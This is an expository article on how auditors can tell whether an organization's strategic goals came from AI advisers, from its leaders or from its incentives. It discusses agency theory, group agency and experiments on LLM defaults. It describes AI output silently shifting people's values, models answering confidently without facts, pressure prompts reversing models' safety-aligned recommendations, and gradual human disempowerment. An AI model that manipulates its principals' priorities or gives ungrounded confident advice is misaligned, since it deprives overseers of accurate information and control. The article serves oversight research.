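# Telling AI-originated goals apart from human goals in AI-assisted organizations

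## What does it mean to say that a goal came from an AI?

Attributing a goal means finding out where the aim behind a decision came from. In a company, ministry or charity that takes advice from artificial intelligence, the aim has three main possible sources. The people in charge may want it. The pay scheme, targets and routines may encourage it, whoever is in charge. Or it may have come from text that an AI system produced, without anyone in the organization having set it. Attribution is difficult mostly because more than one of these is often true at once.

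The question matters most for strategic decisions, which commit an organization to a direction and are hard to reverse. *Inside the C-Suite* (2026), Capgemini Research Institute's survey of 500 top executives, lists entering or leaving a market, major investments, mergers and competitive repositioning as examples. According to *What Makes a Decision Strategic?*, such decisions depend on the firm's other current decisions, on the decisions of other economic actors, and on decisions made at other times. So the aim behind a decision may have entered the organization well before the meeting where people remember making it.

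A human principal is a person or body entitled to set the organization's aims, such as an owner, a board or a chief executive acting within a mandate. The person with the right to decide may not be the one who effectively controls the outcome. An institutional incentive is a reward, rule, target or routine that pushes decisions one way whoever holds the job. *Microfoundations of Organizational Goals* recounts the economist Herbert Simon's 1964 argument that an organization's goals break down into the constraints on people in their roles, and that these constraints are only indirectly related to anyone's personal motives. For example, a manager can pursue a sales target without personally caring about sales.

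The AI systems discussed here are mostly large language models, the kind behind ChatGPT and Claude. *Artificial Intelligence and Strategic Decision-Making* (Csaszar, Ketkar and Kim, 2024) describes them as word-prediction algorithms, trained on a large body of text, that turn out to be able to answer questions, summarize and reason. An executive types a request, perhaps attaches company documents, and gets back text such as a summary, a list of options, a critique or a draft memo. An AI recommendation is any action, ranking or framing that such a system proposes and that someone then puts before a decision-maker.

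Such use is now common, though not yet heavy. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed almost 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. More than two-thirds of top executives used AI regularly and a quarter didn't use it at all. Average use was an hour and a half a week, which is enough time to draft a memo. This use is also hard to see from outside. In *How boards are using AI today* (Cooper and Morrison, 2026), which covered 106 companies, most respondents were unsure whether their own directors used such tools. Capgemini Research Institute cites a study by the software company SAP in which 54% of senior leaders admitted to concealing their AI habits.

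This is why audits are of interest. In an audit, someone who took no part in the decision examines the evidence to establish where the goal came from and how much each source contributed.

### An invented example

In an invented example, a regional grocery chain has sold at low prices for decades. Its board votes to go upmarket, with better stores, fewer discount lines and higher prices. The founder, who still owns a large stake and sits on the board, has wanted this for years. The chief executive's bonus rises with the profit margin, the share of sales left after costs. An AI system drafted, at the chief executive's request, the memo that recommended the move to the board.

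Each of these facts would seem like a full explanation if it were the only one known. The memo is a plausible candidate. Romasanta, Thomas and Levina (2026) found in *Researchers Asked LLMs for Strategic Advice. They Got "Trendslop" in Return* that language models mostly favoured differentiation (standing out from rivals) over commoditization, and the chain moved in roughly that direction.

### Ends and means

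An end is what a decision is for, and a means is a way of achieving it. Simon built his theory of administration on this distinction, which *Herbert A. Simon* (Simonsen, 1994), a set of lecture notes, explains. Every decision rests on value premises, which state what ought to be, and factual premises, which state what is. When the foreman of a public park chooses between mowing, planting and mending roads, the values are standards of appearance, cleanliness and recreational use, and the facts are budgets, work methods and unit costs. An AI system that corrects the foreman's cost figures may change what gets mowed without changing the park's purpose.

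The same goal can be an end at one level of an organization and a means at another. For a store manager, going upmarket is an end, and new shelving is a means to it. But going upmarket is also a means to a higher margin, which is a means to paying dividends or surviving a price war. Simon conceded that a hierarchy of means and ends does not cleanly separate facts from values. Classifying an AI's contribution as a means or an end therefore requires first choosing a level in the hierarchy.

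The workable level is the one at which people had already set an aim. The auditor writes down the aims that the founder and the board demonstrably had, and that the pay scheme demonstrably rewarded, before the AI's output appeared, and then asks whether the output served those aims or added to them. Vague aims complicate this test. If a stated aim does not favour one option over another, whatever decided between them has in practice supplied a goal, at least in part. Suppose the board had resolved only that the company should "thrive". Almost anything is a means to thriving, so on paper the AI could never supply a goal, but that aim cannot explain why the chain went upmarket instead of staying cheap.

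### Origin and transmission

A source originates a goal if it adds the goal, and transmits a goal if it passes on one it received from elsewhere. Suppose the chief executive typed, "How can we raise our margin?" The AI may have written every sentence of the resulting memo, but it transmitted the goal of raising the margin, which came from the bonus scheme by way of the chief executive's request.

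People can also pass on goals that came from an AI. If a strategy director reads an AI's answer in the morning, finds it persuasive, and proposes the idea to colleagues from memory that afternoon, the minutes will record it as the director's idea.

A goal is AI-originated when it, or its weight relative to other goals, entered the organization through an AI's output and nobody inside had set it. This definition traces goals back only to the organization's boundary, which is a sensible place to stop because every goal has earlier sources. A language model's output comes from the text it learned from, the choices of the vendor that trained it, and the user's request. People's goals have outside sources too. The founder, for example, may have picked up the taste for upmarket grocery on a visit to a rival's shop. Without a stopping point, no goal would count as originating with anyone in the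 organization, and the term would not be useful.

Saying that a goal came from an AI identifies where the goal entered the organization. It doesn't imply that the AI wants anything. Researchers can describe a system's tendencies without assuming that it has desires. *AI Behavioral Science* (2026) proposes estimating the objective that a system acts as if it were maximizing, much as economists infer a shopper's preferences from purchases without making claims about the shopper's thoughts. The estimate holds only for the contexts and prompts that the researchers sampled, so a tendency in one kind of business question may not carry over to another.

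Influence does not require intention either. Simon, who had a superior and a subordinate in mind, defined authority as a relation in which one person accepts another's decision as a premise of their own choice without deliberating over it. Yasseri, Cui and Mutzner (2026), in *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines*, point out that delegation and organizational rules can also give authority to a machine's output, even though the system has no human understanding of its role. If the grocery chain's rules require an AI assessment for every large investment, and directors customarily start from its ranking, the ranking has that kind of authority.

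### Four cases, from wording to new goals

An AI can contribute a little or a lot to a goal. The table lists four cases, from the smallest contribution to the largest, using variants of the grocery example.

| What the AI does | In the grocery chain | Source of the goal |
|---|---|---|
| Words a goal already chosen | The board has settled on going upmarket, and the AI drafts the announcement | The board |
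| Finds means to a goal | The chief executive asks how to raise margin, and the AI proposes going upmarket | The bonus scheme |
| Shifts the weight between existing goals | The board has always wanted both cheap food and a sound margin, and after work with the AI it puts margin first | People for the goals, the AI for the new weighting |
| Supplies a goal nobody held | The memo proposes becoming the region's most admired food brand, and the board adopts that aim | The AI |

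Only the last two count as AI-originated. The borders are less firm than a table makes them look.

Wording can carry values. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude and found, among other patterns, people who had the AI write entire value-laden personal messages and apparently used them verbatim. Those were private messages rather than board papers. Still, if the drafted announcement declares that good food is worth paying for, and next year's managers treat that sentence as policy, the drafting has shaped policy as well as expressed a decision.

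An AI's contribution is easiest to miss when it changes how people weigh their values, because there may be no recommendation to find. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026) presented participants with a dilemma between personal advancement and commitments to someone close. The language model's instructions named no values and prohibited it from recommending an action or settling the dilemma. Interacting with the model still shifted participants' value priorities towards personal concerns. The effect was temporary and the dilemma was private, so the result is not evidence that a board would shift in the same way. It does show that a search of an organization's files for AI advice could find nothing even when an AI had influenced people's priorities.

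The origin of a goal is in one respect most contested when nobody held the goal beforehand, though this sounds like the clearest case of a goal coming from an AI. *The Boundaries of Automation* (2026) argues that for at least some tasks the target is not fully specified in advance and emerges through the interaction between person and system. For example, the chief executive might tell the AI about a vague discontent with the chain's image, choose one of three interpretations it offers, and refine that interpretation over several rounds. There may be no single answer to whose goal this is, but an auditor can still ask who first put it into words, who altered it, and who adopted it.

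Adoption should be listed separately. *Understanding-First AI Engineering* (2026) recommends keeping the exploration of goals apart from their authorization. People deciding on a community investment might simulate the consequences of prioritizing energy output or land preservation, and only then take a revised goal through the proper decision process. It also warns that the choice and presentation of alternatives can influence people's preferences along the way. A board vote therefore makes a goal the organization's own and makes the directors answerable for it, but it doesn't establish where the goal came from.

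Whether a goal came from an AI doesn't depend on how autonomous the technology is. *Humans and Technology* (Murray, Rhymer and Sirmon, 2021) sorts joint action by people and machines into four forms, which involve assisting, arresting, augmenting and automating technologies. An automated pricing system can serve a margin target that people set, while a chat assistant that can't act on anything can give a board its next goal.

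### Where an AI's output enters a decision

Strategic decisions take months and pass through stages. *Strategic Decision Making*, a guide to models of the process, lists seven routines from research by the management scholar Henry Mintzberg and colleagues: recognition, diagnosis, search, design, screening, evaluation and choice, and authorization. Four points in this process matter for tracing goals.

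Whoever poses a question has already partly chosen the goal, because "Why is our margin below our rivals'?" leads to a different discussion than "Why are we losing shoppers?" The World Economic Forum's *How AI is rewriting the decisions that leaders need to make* (2026) describes a firm entering a new market whose strategy team has an AI analyse trends, competitors and demand. By the time the leaders meet, a few directions have been set out, and they discuss which to choose. The article argues that people can keep approving decisions after they have stopped framing them. It presents this as a risk and gives no measurements, but the mechanism is familiar from committees that work from someone else's agenda.

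*Generating options.* Csaszar and colleagues asked GPT-4, a model released in 2023, for events that could make business schools obsolete, and then for a plan to thrive in one of those futures. The six-point plan included partnerships with AI companies, which the request had not mentioned. This addition was only a means, but it shows how an auditor would compare what went into the system with what came out. Omissions count too, because if the grocery memo never listed "stay cheap and cut costs", the directors had no chance to reject that option.

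Ranking options means weighing goals against each other. If the chief executive asks an AI for "the best strategy" without specifying weights, the output will still reflect some, usually without stating them. A shift in weights is most likely to go unnoticed at this step, because the board may recognize every goal in the output as its own.

*Writing the justification.* The reasons given in a memo may not support the action it recommends. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) reports an experiment that varied AI advisers' reasons and recommendations separately. One adviser appealed to the participant's own priorities but recommended a different decision from the one those priorities favoured. A grocery memo that emphasises customers' health is therefore weak evidence that health was the aim, since the AI may have written it after everyone had decided. But a justification can also help determine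 the goal, if it persuades a hesitant director before the vote or sets the terms for later decisions.

### What the auditor needs to know

An auditor of the grocery chain would first establish what the founder had proposed, and to whom, before anyone opened the AI system, and when the bonus scheme took its present form. For the memo, the auditor would then check what the chief executive typed, whether the request mentioned margin or the founder's wishes, which options the AI system returned, which ones people struck out, and who edited the draft. The harder, underlying question is whether the board would have voted the same way with no memo, with a different bonus, or with the founder absent.

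Going upmarket may be the right strategy whoever thought of it. Knowing where the goal came from shows the owners where to intervene if they come to regret the choice or fear more like it.

If the aim came from the founder, the other directors can argue against it, outvote the founder or give the chief executive clearer instructions, and as a last resort the owners can replace people. If the bonus produced it, the board has to change the bonus, for instance by rewarding the number of regular shoppers as well as margin. If it came in with the AI's output, the chain can state its own goals and weights in every request, switch systems, or stop using AI for questions of this kind. It should also review its other recent decisions, because the same system may have skewed those too. The problem may also extend beyond the firm. According to the World Economic Forum article, companies that rely on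 the same models may end up with similar assumptions and blind spots.

A remedy aimed at the wrong source can leave the cause in place. If the chain banned the AI system, a founder with the same ambition would hire a consultant to write the memo. If it dismissed the chief executive but kept the bonus, the successor would have the same reason to ask how to raise the margin.

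## How do organizations come to have goals without any AI?

An auditor can call a goal AI-originated only after working out what the organization would have pursued without AI. Companies acted on aims that none of their staff personally held long before they used AI, so the lack of a recorded human author is not by itself a sign that a goal came from an AI. Philosophers and economists have offered several explanations of how such goals arise, and an auditor can use most of them without settling whether a company can literally want something.

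### How a person's act becomes the company's

The philosopher Peter French argued in *The Corporation as a Moral Person* (1979) that a corporation can act for reasons of its own. He based this on what he called the corporation's internal decision structure, which has two parts. An organization chart sets out who holds which position and who answers to whom, and a set of rules, mostly found in company policy, determines when a decision counts as the corporation's. The grocery chain's directors might agree over lunch that they want smarter stores, but the company has decided to go upmarket only once they vote for it in a properly called meeting.

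French's example was Gulf Oil's decision to join a uranium cartel. The executives who voted for it may have had various private reasons. On French's account, Gulf's own reason was the one that connected the decision to established corporate policy. Similarly, the grocery chain's founder might vote to go upmarket out of pride, and the chief executive to earn a bonus, while the chain's own reason is to protect its long-run profits, as its policy requires. Policies often outlast the people who wrote them and bind successors who would have written something else. This answers the objection, which French anticipated, that policy is just whatever the current directors want.

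The organization chart may not show how the firm actually makes decisions, which is a weakness of the theory. If three people settle a matter in a car on Monday and the board ratifies it on Thursday, the decision passes French's test as easily as one the directors argued over for a month. The internal decision structure therefore helps to establish that a decision is the company's, but it doesn't show where the aim came from.

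### How a board can adopt a view that most directors reject

French's rules turn votes into company decisions but don't specify how to combine the votes. Christian List and Philip Pettit, who defended group agency in their book *Group Agency* (2011), showed that the method matters a great deal. Pettit's *Groups with Minds of Their Own* (2003) starts with a court of three judges, who must find a defendant liable if the defendant owed the victim a duty of care and the defendant's negligence caused the harm.

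The same pattern can arise in the grocery chain. Suppose its three board members agree that the chain should go upmarket if and only if discount rivals will keep taking its shoppers and the chain can afford to refit its stores.

| Director | Will rivals keep taking shoppers? | Can the chain afford the refit? | Should it go upmarket? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | Yes | No | No |
| Ben | No | Yes | No |
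| Carla | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

If the directors vote directly on going upmarket, the chain stays cheap by two votes to one. If the chair holds a vote on each of the two reasons and adopts the conclusion that follows from the results, the chain goes upmarket, because each reason has a majority. Every director has reasoned consistently, but different pairs of directors support the two reasons, and only Carla belongs to both.

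Pettit calls this the discursive dilemma. A group can let its view on every question follow its members' votes and risk contradicting itself, or it can keep its views consistent and risk adopting one that most or even all of its members reject. In another of Pettit's examples, three worker-owners consider giving up a pay rise to fund protection against electrocution. They ask whether the danger is serious, whether the measure would work, and whether they can bear the loss of pay. Each worker answers no to a different question, so each opposes the sacrifice. But every question gets two yeses, so the group will make the sacrifice if it decides by voting on each question separately.

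Changing the voting rule doesn't remove the problem. List and Pettit proved in 2002 that no procedure can do all of the following: accept any consistent set of views from the members, count the members equally, apply the same rule to every proposition, and always produce complete and consistent group judgments. Voting on the reasons avoids this result by applying different rules to reasons and conclusions.

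Pettit argues that groups with a shared purpose are under strong pressure to be consistent. Over time they build up a record of judgments that limits what they can coherently decide next. Suppose a political party votes in March against raising taxes and in June for more defence spending. If its members then vote in September to spend more on everything else too, the party will be ridiculed. So it will usually let the earlier votes settle the later question, though it can occasionally revise one of them. A group that reasons this way forms judgments and intentions that can differ sharply from its members'. Pettit concludes that such a group is an intentional subject in its own right.

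A goal that nobody now supports may follow from votes taken years ago, so an auditor has to read old minutes as well as recent ones. Whoever divides a question into parts also influences the answer. If an AI-drafted memo set out the two reasons and the chair put each to a vote, the memo could have changed the outcome from "stay cheap" to "go upmarket" without recommending anything.

### The individualist objection

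Many philosophers think that talk of group minds is shorthand. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Responsibility* explains that methodological individualists challenge the idea that a group can be a moral agent distinct from its members. Pettit responds to a version of this view from Anthony Quinton, who holds that talk of a group's beliefs is an indirect way of talking about its members' beliefs. On this view, saying that the working class is determined to resist anti-union laws means that all or most workers are.

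Pettit replies that this cannot be right for the worker-owners, because the group judges that the sacrifice is worth making and no individual worker does. Requiring the members to be aware of one another's intentions, as some more sophisticated accounts do, doesn't solve the problem. People can be fully aware that they follow majority rule on every question and still produce contradictory positions. For Pettit, the group is a subject because it corrects such contradictions. He doesn't claim that the group could exist without its members or that it has any consciousness.

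An individualist can accept all of this and still point out that the workers' agreement to vote on the reasons explains the result. Directors can also vote tactically. Anna opposes going upmarket and can see that the votes on the two reasons will lead there. If she lies and votes that rivals will not keep taking shoppers, the claim that they will loses its majority and the chain stays cheap. The decision would then look like the group's reasoning but reflect one director's aim, and an auditor who took the recorded votes at face value would miss this.

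The auditor doesn't have to decide which account is right. The vote table shows that directors' private opinions aren't enough to predict what a board will do, and the formal record isn't enough either, because directors may vote tactically. List's *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* draws a parallel between companies and AI systems as non-human, goal-directed agents that can affect the social world. An audit needs only the weaker claim that both can produce a goal that no person in the organization started with.

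### Aims that nobody voted for

Organizations never vote on most of the goals they pursue. In *Administrative Behavior* (1947), Herbert Simon argued that organizations shape conduct largely by supplying the premises from which their members reason. A buyer at the grocery chain receives a budget, a list of approved suppliers and a target for waste, and decides freely within those limits. Because people have limited time and attention, they tend to stop at the first option that is good enough, so these premises affect their decisions more than they would if people could weigh every option.

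Jobs also affect what people notice. In a 1958 study, DeWitt Dearborn and Simon asked 23 executives to read the same case about a steel company and name its most important problem. Five of the six sales executives mentioned sales, compared with five of the other seventeen. The sample was tiny, and later attempts to repeat the finding have had mixed results.

In *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm* (1963), Richard Cyert and James March started instead from the premise that only individual people have goals. A firm is a coalition of managers, workers, shareholders, suppliers and customers, who want different things and bargain over them. Members offer one another inducements to stay, sometimes money and often commitments about policy. Budgets and precedents then fix the bargain in place, so that members don't have to keep renegotiating it.

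The bargain can include conflicting goals. Cyert and March observed that firms live with such conflicts by attending to different goals at different times. A factory under pressure both to keep production smooth and to satisfy customers with special orders may do one and then the other. So if the grocery chain talks about cheap food in spring and margin in autumn, it may have shifted its attention between two goals it already had, and an auditor shouldn't assume that something new, such as an AI system, changed its priorities over the summer.

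In *Theory of the Firm* (1976), Michael Jensen and William Meckling examined what happens when one person acts on another's behalf and their interests differ. A manager who owns all of a firm's shares bears the full cost of spending $1,000 on a nicer office. After selling 40% of the shares, the manager bears only $600 of the cost but still gets the whole office. Owners can pay for monitoring and managers can offer guarantees, but some loss remains because eliminating it would cost more than it saves. Jensen and Meckling thought it was a mistake to ask what a firm's objective is. They saw a firm as a set of contracts that behaves like a market, producing outcomes that no one may have intended.

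Monitoring can also distort how people work. Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom (1991) modelled a worker who divides effort between several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure. Suppose the worker would do a reasonable amount of both kinds of work for a flat salary. If the employer adds a bonus for the measured task, the worker shifts time to it from the unmeasured one, because only the measured work earns extra pay. Their best-known example is a teacher paid by test scores, who has less reason to encourage curiosity. In such cases a flat salary can serve the employer better than a bonus.

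The grocery chain's bonus rewards margin, which accountants can measure every quarter, but not the goodwill of poorer shoppers, which is beyond their measurement. No director ever proposed neglecting those shoppers, but the bonus gives any chief executive a reason to do it. After a few years, an outsider might fairly describe the neglect as the chain's policy.

Some pressures come from outside the firm. *Structural transparency of societal AI alignment through Institutional Logics* (Sarkar and Faik, 2026) uses a sociological theory in which large institutions each supply a standard idea of what strategy is for. In the market, the aim is to increase profit; in the corporation, it is to grow the firm; and in the family, it is to increase the family's honour. A founder-led grocery chain could be pursuing all three. The paper applies the theory to organizations that build AI systems, but an auditor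 could also use one of its methods, which is to count telltale phrases in company documents, such as "value for money" for the market or "return on investment" for the corporation. The auditor would have to use documents from before the firm adopted AI, because a language model trained on business writing will probably produce the same phrases whatever the firm's priorities are.

### When the person with the right to decide doesn't decide

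The pressures described so far act on whoever makes the decision. In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, the economists Aghion and Tirole (1997) distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. Their model explains how one person can have formal authority while another has real authority, even when nobody breaks a rule.

A board and a manager can carry out one project or none. At first all the possible projects look alike to both. Each side investigates, which takes effort. The board has probability *E* of learning what every project is worth, and the manager has probability *e*. The manager then makes a proposal and the board decides. If the board is informed, it picks its own favourite, whatever the manager proposed. If only the manager is informed, the manager proposes the project that suits the manager best. How good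 that project is for the board depends on how well their interests match, which Aghion and Tirole call congruence and write as α.

Suppose there are three projects. For the board, one is worth $100 million, one is worth nothing, and one loses $300 million. The disastrous one would hurt the manager as well, so an informed manager never proposes it. The manager favours one of the other two, and there is a 60% chance that it is also the board's favourite (α = 0.6). An uninformed board has three options:

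- It can approve the proposal, which is worth 0.6 × $100 million, or $60 million on average.
- It can do nothing, which is worth zero.
- It can pick a project blindly, which loses about $67 million on average.

So it approves. It has every right to refuse and no reason to.

Now let the board be informed 20% of the time and the manager 90% of the time. In 20 cases out of 100 the board chooses for itself. In 72 cases (80% × 90%) it approves whatever the manager proposes. In the remaining 8 nobody knows anything and nothing happens. With *B* standing for the value of the board's favourite project, the board's average gain before the cost of its own effort is

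*E* × *B* + (1 − *E*) × *e* × α × *B* = $20 million + $43.2 million = $63.2 million.

Only the 72 approvals matter for attribution. In about 43 of them, a fully informed board would also have chosen the manager's favourite. In the other 29, the board carried out an aim that wasn't its own. The minutes of all 72 meetings could read the same. A high approval rate therefore shows that the manager has real authority, but not that the manager's goals have displaced the board's. To determine that, the auditor needs an estimate of α.

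In the model, if the board studies proposals more closely, the manager puts less effort into investigating, because a manager who expects to be overruled has less to gain from it. Aghion and Tirole call this a trade-off between loss of control and initiative. They also list circumstances that shift real authority downwards while formal rights stay the same, including overloaded superiors, urgent decisions and a subordinate who answers to several bosses. If a board can step in only after work has begun, and reversing the project is expensive, it will also let many projects run that it would have rejected at the outset.

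### When the informed party is an AI

*Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty* (2026) points out that these theories largely predate modern AI and don't consider organizations where an AI model is one of the decision-makers. Part of the model still applies when the proposer is an AI, because an uninformed board approves a proposal when it knows less than the proposer and expects the proposal to be better than nothing. Park (2026) makes this connection in *Behavioural feasible set*, arguing that a system can acquire real authority by proposing the options and framing the trade-offs, even if managers keep the formal sign-off. Park adds that the firm is then delegating to a system whose limits an outside vendor has set.

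The model also predicts that a board will make less effort to inform itself when it has a better adviser. In the example, each extra percentage point in the board's chance of being informed is worth (1 − α*e*) × $1 million. That is $700,000 if the adviser is informed half the time and $400,000 if the adviser is always informed. Making less effort is sensible if the board has judged α correctly. But suppose the adviser is always informed, and the board believes the AI's priorities match its own 95% of the time when the true figure is 60%. The board will then value each percentage point at $50,000, an eighth of its true value, and will check far too little.

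The analogy weakens where Aghion and Tirole's model relies on self-interest. Their subordinate cares about perks, career prospects and the effort a project will take. An AI system has no pay or career, so it can't earn a promotion from the grocery memo. Training rewards some outputs over others, but that happens before the system reaches the firm. These differences change three things.

The trade-off between control and initiative mostly disappears with an AI, because a board can examine its proposals as closely as it likes without making the AI's later work less thorough. Boards therefore have less excuse for not examining proposals closely.

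A firm can bring a manager's aims closer to its own by giving the manager a share of the profits. This and the other usual remedies for diverging interests don't work on a language model, so the firm can only rewrite the request or change vendors.

The most worrying difference between the manager and an AI is what each does when uninformed. In the model, a manager who has learned nothing admits it and recommends doing nothing, because a bad guess would hurt the manager too. An AI has no such stake in the outcome, and language models often give a confident answer whether or not they have the facts. Suppose an uninformed AI proposes one of the three projects at random. Approving its proposals is then worth $47 million on average if the AI is informed 90% of the time, but loses about $3 million if it is informed only half the time. The board should approve unseen proposals only if the AI is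 informed more than about 53% of the time, which the board can't easily judge from a fluent memo. But it can require evidence that rules out the disastrous project before approving a proposal. Aghion and Tirole note that even an uninformed boss can use formal authority this way if the boss can verify the evidence.

A person usually also stands between the AI and the board. The grocery chain's chief executive, who has a bonus and a career to consider, wrote the request, read the answer and chose to forward it. In the model, a subordinate benefits from keeping the boss poorly informed when their interests differ enough. The chief executive may have this motive, though the AI does not. If the chief executive asked for five memos and passed on the one that favoured a higher margin, the chief executive held real authority, and the AI's role was to make the proposal look independent.

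### Institutions that need people less

All these theories assume that an organization is made of people. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues consider what happens as that becomes less true. They argue that economies, states and cultures serve human interests partly because people control them openly, by voting and by choosing what to buy, and partly because these systems have needed people to function. A government needs taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and a company needs staff and customers, so neither can ignore them for long.

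AI could weaken this dependence. If machines do the work more cheaply, competition pushes each firm and state to use them, even those whose leaders would rather not. Open forms of control may then weaken too, because people whose labour is no longer needed have less to bargain with. The systems also affect one another. For example, wealth can buy political influence, which can then be used to protect that wealth. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that humanity could lose its influence gradually, perhaps permanently, without any AI system seeking power.

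Applied to a single company, the argument implies that an AI system can remove resistance to a goal without supplying the goal. Suppose the margin bonus favours closing the chain's stores in poor towns. In the past, regional managers had to draw up the list of closures, and some of them would have objected, delayed or telephoned a newspaper. Now an AI system draws up the list in an afternoon. The goal still comes from the bonus, but the closures might not have happened if the AI hadn't taken over the managers' task. An auditor who asks only "Who supplied the goal?" can miss this effect, so they should record it separately from the goal's origin.

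One objection is that people will still own the companies and write the laws. Shareholders already receive dividends from firms in which they do no work. Aghion and Tirole's model suggests why this may not be enough, since an owner who doesn't understand a decision ends up approving it. But owners could use their own AI systems to become better informed, and whether they would benefit overall depends on how well those systems represent them.

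Kulveit and colleagues' argument applies even if every AI system does what its user wants. A chief executive with a perfectly obedient system still has the margin bonus and still faces competitors, and the system passes those pressures on more efficiently. Obedient AI would help people keep control only if they also used it to change the rules under which they compete, which is possible but requires them to act together.

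The historical premise is also doubtful. Slave economies depended completely on human labour and treated the labourers terribly, while modern welfare states support many people who will never work again. So dependence on people is neither sufficient nor necessary for treating them well. The weaker claim that dependence helps restrain institutions survives, but nobody has measured how much it helps. Yotzov and colleagues found that executives use AI only lightly, so for now many people are still in a position to object.

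## What preferences do AI advisers bring to business decisions?

An AI system has defaults, which are the recommendations it tends to give when a request leaves the matter open. A board can't guess these from pay or career, as it might with a human adviser, because the system has neither. Researchers have measured some of these defaults by asking a system the same business question many times and counting the answers.

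### How far can a firm move an AI's default?

Once a language model has learned to predict text, the vendor usually adjusts it towards goals such as honesty and avoiding harm, partly by using people's ratings of its answers. A firm that rents the finished system can't redo this second stage, called post-training. Park, of the Bank for International Settlements, wanted to know how far the firm's own requests can still shift the system's recommendations.

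Suppose an AI system answers a neutrally worded question many times and recommends option B in 90% of its answers. That share is its baseline, *p*₀. Extra context, such as news of a financial crisis, may change the share to *p*. Park assumes that training limits how far *p* can move from *p*₀, and calls the range of recommendations within that limit the behavioural feasible set.

Park measures the departure with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. Imagine an observer who sees only the system's answers and wants to know whether it has left its baseline. The KL divergence is the average strength of the evidence that each new answer provides. It is zero if the pattern of answers hasn't changed, and large if the system now often gives answers that were very rare before. With two options, the formula is

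*d*(*p* ‖ *p*₀) = *p* ln(*p*/*p*₀) + (1 − *p*) ln((1 − *p*)/(1 − *p*₀)).

The result is in nats, the unit used with natural logarithms. The feasible set contains every *p* for which the result is at most κ, a budget that depends mainly on the vendor's training and can differ between questions.

A recommendation has reversed when fewer than half of the answers favour B. The divergence grows as *p* falls further below *p*₀, so the cheapest reversal is one that only just crosses the halfway line. Putting *p* = ½ into the formula gives the smallest budget that could allow a reversal:

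*d*(½ ‖ *p*₀) = −½ ln(4*p*₀(1 − *p*₀)).

- At *p*₀ = 0.90, the bracket is 4 × 0.90 × 0.10 = 0.36, and the threshold is about 0.51 nats.
- At *p*₀ = 0.99, the bracket is 4 × 0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0396, and the threshold is about 1.61 nats.

A system that favours B 99% of the time therefore needs about three times the budget of one that favours it 90% of the time, although the two would look similar to someone who asked only once or twice.

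Nobody outside the vendor can observe κ, so Park tested whether realistic pressure would push systems past the threshold. The experiment used 20 business scenarios, each with two defensible options. Option A served a legitimate business purpose but somewhat compromised aims that vendors publish, such as safety, honesty and privacy. Option B fitted those aims. In one scenario, a food producer finds contamination that is below the legal limit but rising. It can keep producing and monitor the problem (A), or halt production until it finds the source (B).

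Park presented every scenario in four ways: neutrally, with pressure from shareholders, in a financial crisis, and with a threat from competitors. Park ran each variant 50 times, which gave 4,000 answers per model. The models were OpenAI's GPT-5 mini, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, and two versions of a small Llama model from Meta, one before post-training ("base") and one after ("instruct"). The table covers only the scenarios in which a model favoured B at baseline.

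| Model | Scenarios favouring B at baseline | Average share of B answers, neutral | Average share of B answers, under pressure | Reversals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama base | 10 of 20 | 58% | 43% | 20 of 30 (66.7%) |
| Llama instruct | 19 of 20 | 92% | 82% | 5 of 57 (8.8%) |
| GPT-5 mini | 20 of 20 | 100% | 74% | 15 of 60 (25.0%) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20 of 20 | 100% | 98% | 1 of 60 (1.7%) |

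Park concludes that post-training creates a preference for B and then makes it hard to overturn. The evidence for the preference is good, because the two Llama versions differ only in their post-training. The evidence that post-training makes the preference hard to overturn is weaker. Pressure moved the Llama base model by only 15 percentage points, compared with 26 for GPT-5 mini, but that was enough to reverse the base model's preference because it started so close to 50%. A small model that has learned only to continue text may not follow a business question well, so its answers may have started near 50% because they were close to random.

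The results also differed by subject. Neither commercial model reversed in the scenarios about physical safety or honesty. In those about third-party welfare, GPT-5 mini reversed in 78% of the pressured cases and Claude Haiku 4.5 in 11%. A firm's choice between these vendors therefore also affects which trade-offs its adviser treats as negotiable.

Park argues that better prompting cannot solve this problem, but the experiment doesn't establish that, because its prompts were deliberately simple. The crisis prompt, for example, said that bankruptcy was likely within months unless the company cut costs at once. A careful firm would also state how its board ranked the company's aims, and that might change the answers more than a description of pressure does.

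### Whose interests come first?

Park also asked the two Llama versions to rank five groups in eight decisions, such as how to cut costs or whether to move a factory. The groups were shareholders, employees, customers, local communities and advocates of sustainability. After post-training, the model put shareholders first in 28% of its answers, down from 69%, and customers first in 42%, up from 8%.

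Post-training left the rankings about as uneven as before. Park's measure of unevenness is 0 if all five groups receive equal weight on average and 0.4 if the model gives the same ranking every time. It was about 0.32 before post-training and 0.30 after. Neither version was neutral, and a firm that took its priorities from either would have adopted priorities that were not its own. Park did not test whether a simple instruction could even out the ranking.

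This makes the vendor a fourth possible source of goals, alongside the people in charge, the institution's incentives and the AI's output. The vendor's choices shape that output and can affect thousands of firms at once. A goal that counts as AI-originated inside the grocery chain may be one that the vendor set in training, or a by-product that the vendor never intended and would like to remove. Auditors can sometimes tell which, because Anthropic and OpenAI both publish documents that describe how their models should behave. If a default matches a published principle, the vendor probably intended it. But many of the defaults that matter in business will not appear in such a document, because a general principle such as avoiding harm doesn't settle whether customers rank above employees.

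Vendor defaults can persist despite direct instructions. *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025) reports that Claude 3.5 Haiku kept cooperating at its usual rate in strategic games even when its instructions described it as selfish. The paper concludes that choosing a model is a strategic decision for anyone building a system of several AI agents.

People may sometimes choose an AI adviser because of its defaults. Park suggests that organizations might hand over their most contested decisions because the system rules some options out, which avoids arguments. Park has no data on this, but the practice would complicate an audit. If the grocery chain's directors sent every food safety dispute to a system they knew would favour caution, then caution was at least partly their own aim.

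### A preference for fashionable strategies

Park's scenarios set business aims against ethical ones. Romasanta and colleagues studied ordinary questions of strategy, in which neither option is more ethical than the other. They asked seven AI systems, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok, to choose a side in seven common dilemmas:

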